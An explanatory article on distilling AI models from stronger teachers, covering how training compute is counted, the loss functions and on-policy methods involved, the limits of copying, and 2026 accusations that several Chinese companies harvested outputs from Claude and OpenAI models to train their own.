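# Distillation from stronger models and the measurement of AI capability per unit of compute

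## What is distillation, and what does "capability per compute" measure?

Distillation is training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Developers like the method because a student can reach a given level of ability with much less computation than it would need if it learned from ordinary text alone. This makes it harder to measure how efficiently developers turn computation into ability, because the usual measure counts the student's computation but not the teacher's.

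A small experiment from early 2025 shows the problem. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released for anyone to download, and trained it further on 1,000 mathematics and science questions, each with a chain of reasoning and an answer written by Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. It raised the model's score from 8 to 15 out of 30 on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American secondary-school students, and from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. When the researchers also made the model keep thinking by inserting the word "Wait" each time it tried to stop, it solved 17 AIME problems, compared with Gemini's 18.

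The test has only thirty problems, so the size of the gain is imprecise. Some of the gain also comes from the new model writing longer reasoning before it answers, which uses more compute each time the model is run. To check whether this extra compute alone could explain the gain, the researchers let the original model answer each problem up to 64 times and took the majority answer, but this did not close the gap.

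The 26 minutes of fine-tuning can't have used enough compute to explain the seven extra problems. Alibaba had also used compute to train the original model, and Google to train Gemini and generate reasoning for 59,029 questions, from which the researchers chose their 1,000. Muennighoff and colleagues think Alibaba's share matters most, because the original model's trillions of tokens of training text already contained a great deal of reasoning and the fine-tuning "just activates it". A week after the release, they had DeepSeek's R1 model rewrite the reasoning for the same 1,000 questions and repeated the training. The score on the 2025 AIME rose from 26.7% with Gemini as teacher to 50.0% with R1. But if fine-tuning only activated existing ability, the choice of teacher should matter less than that, though a better teacher may simply activate more of it.

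A student's own compute is the compute used in its training runs, excluding the teacher's. Its borrowed capability is the capability it would lack if it had been trained with the same amount of its own compute but no teacher.

### Counting the computation

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Qwen2.5-32B has about 32 billion of them. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training comes after that and includes teaching the model to follow instructions or to reason at length. The s1 experiment is an example of post-training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A benchmark, such as the AIME problems, is a fixed set of test questions used to compare models.

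The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. For most language models a short formula gives the total to a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. The backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change each parameter, takes about four more operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models, explains this in its method guide, *Estimation*. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, the guide counts only the active ones. If training goes through the text several times, each time counts.

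The European Commission (2025) calculates training compute for several models in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. One model has 1.54 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 1.54 billion × 18 trillion, or about 1.66 × 10^23 FLOP.

The same formula gives the compute used to fine-tune s1. The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, and the researchers trained on them five times, which takes about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Compute can also be estimated from chip time. Training used sixteen H100s for 26 minutes. At their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and the 30 to 50% utilisation that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs, that comes to between 7 × 10^18 and 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. The two estimates agree to within a factor of three, which is about as close as such estimates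 usually get. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says Alibaba's pre-training text contained 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter model saw all of it, pre-training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 800,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. On a chart of ability against training compute, the s1 model therefore sits almost directly above the model it started from, because fine-tuning greatly improved its ability while adding very little compute.

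Many figures on such charts are much rougher than this one. Epoch AI grades its estimates by confidence. The best grade allows an error of a factor of three in either direction, and the worst a factor of about 31. When a developer publishes almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to score as well. This method would overestimate the compute used to train a distilled student. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how compute and benchmark scores relate, because the estimates already assume a relationship between them.

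### How a stronger model gets into a weaker one

In its oldest sense, distillation uses the teacher's logits, the raw scores a language model gives every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. A standard calculation turns these scores into probabilities, and the developer trains the student to match them for every possible token. This gives the student much more information than the single token the teacher ends up writing. The developer needs access to these numbers, so in practice it usually owns the teacher or can download it. According to a joint essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, Meta trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models this way, distilling from a much larger version called Behemoth.

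Most outsiders can't see a commercial model's full probabilities, but they can buy its text. A developer can collect a teacher's answers or reasoning traces and fine-tune a student on them as if people had written them. The s1 model was trained this way, with Gemini as the teacher. The amount of text can be small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 students on around 4 billion tokens, about a five-thousandth of the pre-training text behind Qwen2.5.

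Teachers can also contribute much earlier, by writing part of the pre-training text. In the best-known case, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote training material for Microsoft's phi-4. The joint essay estimates that generating this synthetic data took compute equal to about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training budget. The essay calls phi-4 an extreme example, but the practice is common. Alibaba's developers used models to write pre-training text for Qwen2, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024). They expanded that collection for Qwen2.5, so the s1 model had probably learned from synthetic data before it was trained on Gemini's output.

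Finally, developers can train on another model's outputs unintentionally. People post chatbot answers on forums, websites and code repositories, and developers collect them along with other text from the web. A developer in this position did not choose the teacher and may not be able to identify its outputs. The European Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data on the grounds that such data "may be indistinguishable" from other public data. It is hard to establish how much ability models gain this way because there is no clean record of which pages a model wrote.

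Distillation originally meant only training on the teacher's full probabilities. The more common sense now is looser and also includes training on generated text. Epoch AI calls this wider use inaccurate but uses the word that way too. A researcher who applies the strict definition to remove "distilled" models from a dataset will take out the small Llama 4 models but leave in s1 and phi-4.

### Ability divided by computation

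Capability per compute is hard to calculate as a simple ratio because capability has no natural unit and does not grow in proportion to compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by fitting a single scale to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal, and its score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the difficulty. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, is at 2.65.

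A single number can't capture everything a model is good at, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's models do better at coding than their place on the scale predicts and worse on a benchmark that uses images. For a rough comparison of efficiency it serves well enough, because capability on this scale rises in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k log F + b

Here C is capability and F is training compute. The slope k is how much capability rises when compute is multiplied by a given factor. The term b represents the quality of the methods, so a model with a higher b gets more capability from the same compute. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with each generation built to one recipe at several sizes. Their estimate was 0.168, using natural logarithms, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to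 capability.

A gain in capability can therefore be restated as a reduction in the compute needed. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match its effect. In this model it is exp(ΔC/k), where ΔC is the rise in capability. If a student gains 0.3 units of capability from a teacher and k is 0.168, its developer appears to have found a way to do with one unit of compute what used to take six. That is roughly the gain Ho and colleagues attribute to a year of algorithmic progress, meaning the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. The conversion is unreliable, since k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama generations and the same 0.3 units could therefore look like a 4.5-fold to 12-fold reduction. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their data when they estimated the trend, because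 compute from outside a model's final training run might distort the relation they wanted to measure.

Forecasters use capability per unit of compute to separate progress that comes from bigger budgets, which chip supply and money may limit, from progress that comes from better methods. Others use it to compare laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and speculatively guesses that OpenAI's o1, R1's closest rival at the time, took ten times as much. If part of such a gap comes from training on a rival's outputs, the comparison overstates the follower's efficiency because it leaves out the compute the rival used.

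Regulators rely implicitly on capability per compute when they set rules by training compute, since they assume compute gives a fair idea of ability. Under the European Union's AI Act, training compute above 10^23 FLOP is one criterion for classifying a model as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Above 10^25 FLOP, further duties apply, including notifying the Commission within two weeks, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A student model can have the ability that lawmakers had in mind and still fall below the threshold.

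DistilBERT, an early example from the joint essay by Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers, shows how much it can matter whether the teacher's compute is counted. This student of Google's language model BERT kept 97% of BERT's capability with about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Counting only the student's compute gives a more than thirtyfold saving. Including the teacher's training gives a total slightly higher than BERT's alone, even before adding the compute BERT used to produce outputs for the student. Both calculations are correct, because a developer who already has BERT needs only the additional 3%, but nobody could have trained DistilBERT with so little compute without BERT.

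### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Which sum to use depends on whether the question is about catch-up progress or frontier progress, which people often confuse. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. An analyst can measure it by tracking when later models match an earlier model's score and how much less compute they used, which requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Frontier progress is how much improved methods raise the best capability reachable with a given amount of compute. It is harder to observe because it depends on what older methods would have achieved with more compute than anyone gave them. Researchers have to estimate this, for instance by extrapolating from families of models built with the same recipe at different sizes.

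Distillation bears most directly on catch-up progress, since it needs a teacher that already has the ability. Epoch AI makes this distinction in discussing how companies with little compute might compete. It argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps them catch up, and that only their own new methods or better data offer a chance of passing the leader. The s1 model is an unusually clear example of catch-up progress. It came within one AIME problem of its teacher after a few hours of chip time, but OpenAI's o1 had already scored 74.4% on the same test.

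## How does a small model learn from a stronger one?

Ordinary pre-training corrects each of a language model's predictions towards the token the writer used. Distillation keeps this procedure but changes the target. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and the form that most later work builds on. They wanted to move what a large, expensive model had learned into a small one cheap enough to run for many users.

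They argued that a trained model's probabilities for wrong answers contain useful information. An image classifier may assign a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability of it being a carrot. The label "BMW" is a hard target and contains none of this information. The teacher's full list of probabilities is a soft target, and a student can learn from it which answers resemble each other.

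Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets. The researchers then removed every 3 from the transfer images. The smaller network still recognised most of the 3s in the test, and after they raised its score for the answer "3" by a fixed amount, it got 98.6% of them right. It can only have learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

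### The loss and a worked example

A model turns its logits into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. For token i with logit z_i, the probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose a teacher gives the three tokens in its vocabulary probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Raising T to 2 flattens these to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Hinton and colleagues used a temperature of 20 on the digits because the teacher put nearly all the probability on one answer, so the informative differences among the others, such as one in a million against one in a billion, hardly affected training. Language models usually spread probability much more widely over possible next tokens. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and got the best students with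 T at 1.

The student has its own probabilities q_i, say 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The distillation loss measures how badly they fit the teacher's:

L = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.986. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) splits the loss into two parts. The first is the teacher's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, which is 0.898 here. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0.088 here and falls to zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training the student doesn't change the teacher's entropy, so lowering the loss means reducing the KL divergence.

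Training does this using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as a logit rises. At T = 1, the gradient on each of the student's logits is q_i − p_i, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. The table compares training on the soft target with training on a single token drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities.

| Target | Gradient on first logit | On second | On third |
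|---|---|---|---|
| Soft target (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First token as label (60% of draws) | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second token as label (30% of draws) | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third token as label (10% of draws) | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Average over many draws | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The soft target is the average of many sampled labels, so it gives at once the signal that they give only on average. In this example, a single sampled label pushes the first logit in the wrong direction 40% of the time, and its gradient has a standard deviation of 0.49, more than twice the size of the signal. Averaging 24 labels drawn at the same point in the text would reduce the random error to half the signal.

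This holds well beyond three tokens. *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves that, for models that forecast numerical series, the distilled gradient has the same mean as the sampled one and never has a larger variance.

The proof compares soft targets with labels drawn from the same source, but ordinary text comes from human writers, and a teacher's probabilities only approximate how people write. A student that learns from soft targets therefore avoids the randomness of individual writers but picks up the teacher's systematic errors. This helps the student when the teacher's probabilities are close to the true ones, which can fail even if the teacher's top guess is usually right. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) gives this as part of the reason that making a teacher more accurate sometimes makes its students worse.

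### Learning from written answers

Most distillation of reasoning uses the teacher's text rather than its probabilities, partly because of commercial secrecy. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) adds that models from different families split text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't line up.

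Each sampled label in the table is one token of the teacher's text. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article by Kevin Lu published by the AI company Thinking Machines, therefore treats training on samples as an unbiased estimate of training on the full probabilities. Samples make the training signal noisier, but training on more text can average out the noise.

Developers rarely use the teacher's text as is, though. In the procedure that Kajitsuka and colleagues describe, the teacher answers questions with known answers. The developer discards every solution whose final answer is wrong and trains the student to predict the remaining ones token by token. The student therefore learns to imitate the teacher only on the occasions when it was right, so the answer key adds information that the teacher's own probabilities don't contain.

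To build the first reasoning examples for its largest Qwen3 models, Alibaba's Qwen team dropped questions that an older model could answer without reasoning, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The team's existing reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then wrote several solutions to each remaining question. The team discarded solutions that were wrong, repetitive or guessed, that changed language midway, or that closely resembled its held-back test questions. It kept the final set small so that later training would have room to improve on what the model had copied.

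DeepSeek relied much more heavily on copying for its small models. It fine-tuned them on about 800,000 examples from R1 and ran no trial-and-error training on them (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). Over the following months, groups trying to reproduce these models mostly built the same kind of dataset, which pairs each mathematics or coding problem with one or more checked solutions from R1 (*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

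### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student that trains only on the teacher's solutions sees only the situations that the teacher gets into. When it works alone and makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, its training hasn't covered what to do next, so it makes further mistakes. Song and Zheng cite a result from research on imitation that if a learner makes small errors even on the expert's path, the worst-case damage can grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length of a solution could quadruple the damage.

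On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text and the teacher score it. After the student attempts a problem, the teacher processes the finished attempt once to compute the probability it would have assigned to each token at that point. A token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

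In the three-token example, a student that wrote the third token would score log(0.1/0.2), or about −0.69, while the first token would score 0.41. Thinking Machines gives a more realistic example, a trick question about how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. The student treats it as arithmetic and gets it wrong. The tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning get the largest penalties, and the wrong final answer gets almost none because it was predictable after that reasoning.

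Averaged over the student's own choices, these scores measure a KL divergence with the roles of the two models reversed. The direction makes little difference when the student can match the teacher (here the two values are 0.088 and 0.092), but it matters when the student can't. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher whose probabilities have two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. Under the ordinary divergence, the student's single peak stretches across both of the teacher's and puts much of its weight between them, where the teacher puts little. Under the reversed divergence, it covers just one of them. If a small model can solve a problem in either of two ways, using one is better than blending both.

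In the simplest version of the method, a low score identifies a bad token but not a better one. If the student writes the third token and training makes that token less likely, the first and second logits rise by equal amounts because the student gave those tokens equal probability, even though the teacher gives the first token twice the probability of the second. Comparing the two models over the whole vocabulary avoids this but takes far more memory, so many developers compare only the student's most likely tokens. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes all three versions and names the Chinese models Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as recent examples of the method's use.

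Developers now usually combine copying and scoring. The Qwen team first trained its smaller Qwen3 models on the teacher's answers, then had them write their own answers and trained them to match the logits of one of two larger Qwen3 models. In a typical recipe, from *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student trains on 20,000 teacher solutions and then makes four attempts at each of 50,000 further problems. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) extends the method to mid-training, the stage between pre-training and post-training. The student continues ordinary passages for up to 512 tokens while the teacher scores 16 candidate tokens at each position. This works on text that has no right answer because it needs no answer key.

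On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher did not write, so a service that returns only text can't act as the teacher.

### Why copying is cheaper than searching

Without a teacher, a model can learn a skill such as mathematical reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, in this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training ran for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. That is about 5.3 million attempts, each of which could run to 32,768 tokens, or 65,536 in the last part of training. This training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%.

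Much of this effort teaches the model nothing. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, point out that the algorithm DeepSeek used learns from differences between attempts at the same question, so a question has no effect if every attempt fails. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred will fail eight attempts in a row 92% of the time. When an attempt does succeed, the model receives a single score for a solution that may be thousands of tokens long, with no indication of which steps mattered. Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as providing a roughly fixed number of bits of information per attempt, while distillation provides an amount that grows with the length of the text.

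A student skips the failed attempts because it learns from solutions the teacher has already found. Kim and colleagues showed this with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. Reinforcement learning raised its MATH500 score from 62.6% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning the original model on answers written by the improved version raised its score to 74.2%. Fine-tuning the original on its own correct answers added only 0.8 points, so the gain must have come from the content of the better solutions, not from extra training.

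Thinking Machines ran a similar test with on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning took 70 training steps to reach a certain level of performance, while a student that learned from the resulting model reached it in fewer than 10, using an estimated fiftieth to hundredth of the compute. The Qwen team compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter model and found that distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours, against 17,920 for reinforcement learning, and gave better scores. Neither distillation figure includes the compute used to train the teacher, and the search took place during that training.

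Searching for solutions takes a lot of compute, and for small models it may also work poorly. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter model on R1's solutions and another by direct reinforcement learning. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the first scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME and the second 47.0%. A weak model produces good solutions too rarely to learn much from them.

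Kim and colleagues also have evidence on whether a teacher gives a student new abilities or only activates ones it already has, as Muennighoff and colleagues suspected of s1. They trained a student on a teacher's answers to questions that the student could already solve at least occasionally. The student became more reliable, but the set of questions it could solve at least once in 256 tries hardly grew. DeepSeek's student of the same size, which had learned from the 800,000 R1 examples, did become able to solve new questions. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the range of questions a model can solve only when the teacher's text contains knowledge that the student lacks. The comparison isn't clean, since DeepSeek's student presumably also saw far more text, but it suggests that distillation can improve reliability or widen range, depending on the choice of training questions.

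A teacher can therefore save compute in two ways. Its soft targets reduce the noise in each correction, which helps at any stage of training but requires the teacher's probabilities. Its finished solutions let the student skip the search for a solution, and they can be plain text. Thinking Machines argues that pre-training is much harder to shortcut than reinforcement learning, because pre-training consists of absorbing a vast amount of information and involves little search for a strategy that someone could write down.

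### The limits of copying

A small model has less room than a large one, and no teacher changes that. Busbridge and colleagues describe the loss of a model trained on ordinary text with the formula

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. As D grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks to zero and the first stays, so the loss of a model of a given size has a floor that more text cannot lower. Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation can't reach a lower loss than ordinary training when both have enough data or compute, though a student approaches the same floor sooner. Theory gives a similar result for linear regression, a much simpler setting. According to work reviewed in *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation*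 (2026), even the best teacher gives no advantage over the data itself when there are more examples than parameters, but a well-chosen teacher helps when there are fewer.

A student should therefore gain less capability from soft targets as its own compute grows. This applies to pre-training loss. Reasoning may behave differently, because training longer on ordinary text does not necessarily expose a model to the solutions that a search would have found.

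A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. When Busbridge and colleagues held the student fixed and improved the teacher, the student at first got better and eventually got worse, while the divergence between the two models rose throughout. In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested students of various sizes, using models below 3 billion parameters, and found that the best teacher was consistently about 2.5 times as large as the student. Busbridge and colleagues think size is not the only factor, since in their experiments a student with a larger training budget could make use of a stronger teacher.

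The 2.5 rule does not hold everywhere, since DeepSeek successfully used R1, with 671 billion parameters, to teach a student with 1.5 billion. One possible reason is that the student learned from text, which carries less information per token than logits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this loss of information may also ease the capacity gap, because the student has less detail to match.

Kajitsuka and colleagues tested directly for the gap in text, using 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. Among the tasks where distillation worked, they saw signs of the gap in eight of eleven when the two teachers differed in size, but in only two of ten when they differed in how long they reasoned. When one teacher was much better than the other at a task, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's students. For a developer choosing a teacher, the gap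 is real but usually smaller than the benefit of a stronger teacher.

They also reran an earlier study's experiments on mathematics, adding the students' original scores for comparison, and found that distillation had made most students worse. Their explanation is that recent models already reason well and that fine-tuning on another model's solutions overwrites some of that ability.

On-policy distillation can do the same kind of damage. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family, which scored slightly higher but had not been trained that way. The student fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning. Distilling it from its own earlier version, a much weaker teacher, had almost exactly the same effect. In their other experiments, teachers helped most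 when they reasoned similarly to the student and had learned something in training that the student had not.

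## Which models learned from stronger ones, and how can outsiders tell?

Some developers disclose which teacher model they used. The table lists well-known models with disclosed teachers, how each model learned from its teacher, and whether its developer owned the teacher.

| Model | Teacher | Route | Developer's own teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter sizes (Google, 2024) | A larger Google model | Full probabilities in pre-training | Yes |
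| Gemma 3 (Google, 2025) | Larger Google models | Full probabilities in pre-training and post-training | Yes |
| phi-4 (Microsoft, 2024) | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Synthetic training text | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 students (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | Written solutions | Yes |
| Llama 4, small and mid-sized (Meta, 2025) | Llama 4 Behemoth | Full probabilities | Yes |
| Smaller Qwen3 models (Alibaba, 2025) | Larger Qwen3 models | Written answers, then on-policy distillation | Yes |
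| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | Other developers' open models | Written solutions in post-training | No |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi, 2025) | Specialised versions of the same model | On-policy distillation | Yes |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu, 2026) | Versions from earlier stages of its training | On-policy distillation | Yes |

Most of these teachers belong to the student's own developer, but that developer may not have paid for all the training behind the student's ability. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama models, which were already capable.

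Small research groups are often open about using someone else's model as a teacher. NovaSky, a lab at UC Berkeley, built a reasoning model for $450 by distilling one of Alibaba's open models, according to a January 2025 Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint. Developers of open models usually allow distillation if they get credit. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A company that trained a commercial model on those outputs would have good reason not to disclose it, so the table probably leaves out the cases that matter most for comparing rivals.

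It also leaves out most of the cheaper models that closed laboratories sell. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller versions for customers. Epoch AI treats OpenAI's "mini" models as distilled in this way.

A disclosed teacher model may itself have learned from an undisclosed one. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* suggests that Inkling, a model from a Western laboratory, drew legally on Kimi, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Kimi had learned from Anthropic's Claude models, Inkling could have some of Claude's ability even if its developer never used Claude.

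### Accusations and replies

In January 2025, soon after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had seen indications that DeepSeek had distilled the models behind ChatGPT. DeepSeek did not respond to the Wall Street Journal's request for comment. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models. Forbes reported that Google warned the same month of a rise in attempts to distil Gemini, without naming any company.

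On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude. MiniMax generated over 13 million, on coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot generated over 3.4 million, which also covered data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek generated a little over 150,000, about a fifth of the number of examples it had used to train smaller models on the outputs of its own R1 model.

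Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric. A developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the student learns which of its own attempts Claude rates highly. The student still learns from a stronger model, but it doesn't train on Claude's text, so a test for Claude's phrasing in the student's output would probably miss this kind of distillation.

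In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger figures in September.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says it collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Claude's reasoning on coding and long multi-step tasks |
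| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Claude's reasoning, and its answers to Kimi users |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Claude's reasoning, and its answers to DeepSeek users |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Claude's reasoning, and its help in grading and cleaning training data |
| Xiaomi | Over 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April | Claude's responses to sessions that users had held with Xiaomi's models |

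These figures add up to about 190 million. An Economist article carried by Hindustan Times describes them as more than 180 million messages in five months, but no company's count covers all five months. DeepSeek's covers two weeks, at about 860,000 exchanges a day, and Alibaba's covers three months, at an average of about 1.6 million a day. DeepSeek's total is about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was about half. Alibaba's September figure also overlaps with its June one, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

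Not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to clean up reasoning it had already distilled. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. According to Anthropic, Moonshot kept at least some of those answers and extracted reasoning from them for training.

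Outsiders can only guess how much text this came to. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude by February, or about 7,700 for each of its 13 million exchanges. At that length, 190 million exchanges would contain about 1.5 trillion tokens. The true total could be very different, because a grading request may be short and a long coding session may repeat the same text many times. But even a hundredth of that estimate would be more than the 4 billion or so tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to train its R1 students.

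Anthropic can count the requests that reach its own service, but outsiders can't check the count or who sent them. It attributes the campaigns to specific companies with high confidence, using account and network records, and says that industry partners corroborated some of the February cases. Showing that the answers went into a particular model is harder. Before MiniMax's new model came out, Anthropic matched the timing of the requests to the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use. Anthropic also says that SenseTime staff used Claude to launch and monitor training runs, which would have let Anthropic see some of the training itself. It says that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it traced the answers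 to those models.

Anthropic has a stake in how people read this evidence. It competes with these companies, and it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for US export controls on chips, which it has consistently supported.

The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had not commented publicly when Forbes wrote about them. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours, according to *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit.

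China's government has replied more fully, though to the US government. On 8 September the US cyber defence agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China) of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and a pretext for monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The ministry also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times. That is true of distillation in general, and Anthropic agrees, but it doesn't settle whether these companies collected the outputs they are accused of collecting.

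Chinese authorities have since opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot after an allegation that the companies sent customers' sensitive data to Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches*. The investigations may confirm that the requests took place without showing whether the companies used Claude's responses for training.

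The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how little evidence outsiders may have. Days after the model's release in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build it. He cited information held by the US government, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and that some credited K3's technical innovations. Anthropic's later account of Moonshot's activity mentions its Opus models but not Fable, so Anthropic's published figures are not evidence for Kratsios's specific claim. The omission doesn't refute him, since the government may have had other sources.

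To find evidence that didn't come from an accuser, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It published the review in November 2026, and The Straits Times carried it. Several of the papers name the American models used to produce their training data. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train a version of Qwen2.5-72B. An April 2025 paper by Alibaba researchers describes using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents,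 then training a smaller model on those plans to organise such teams' work.

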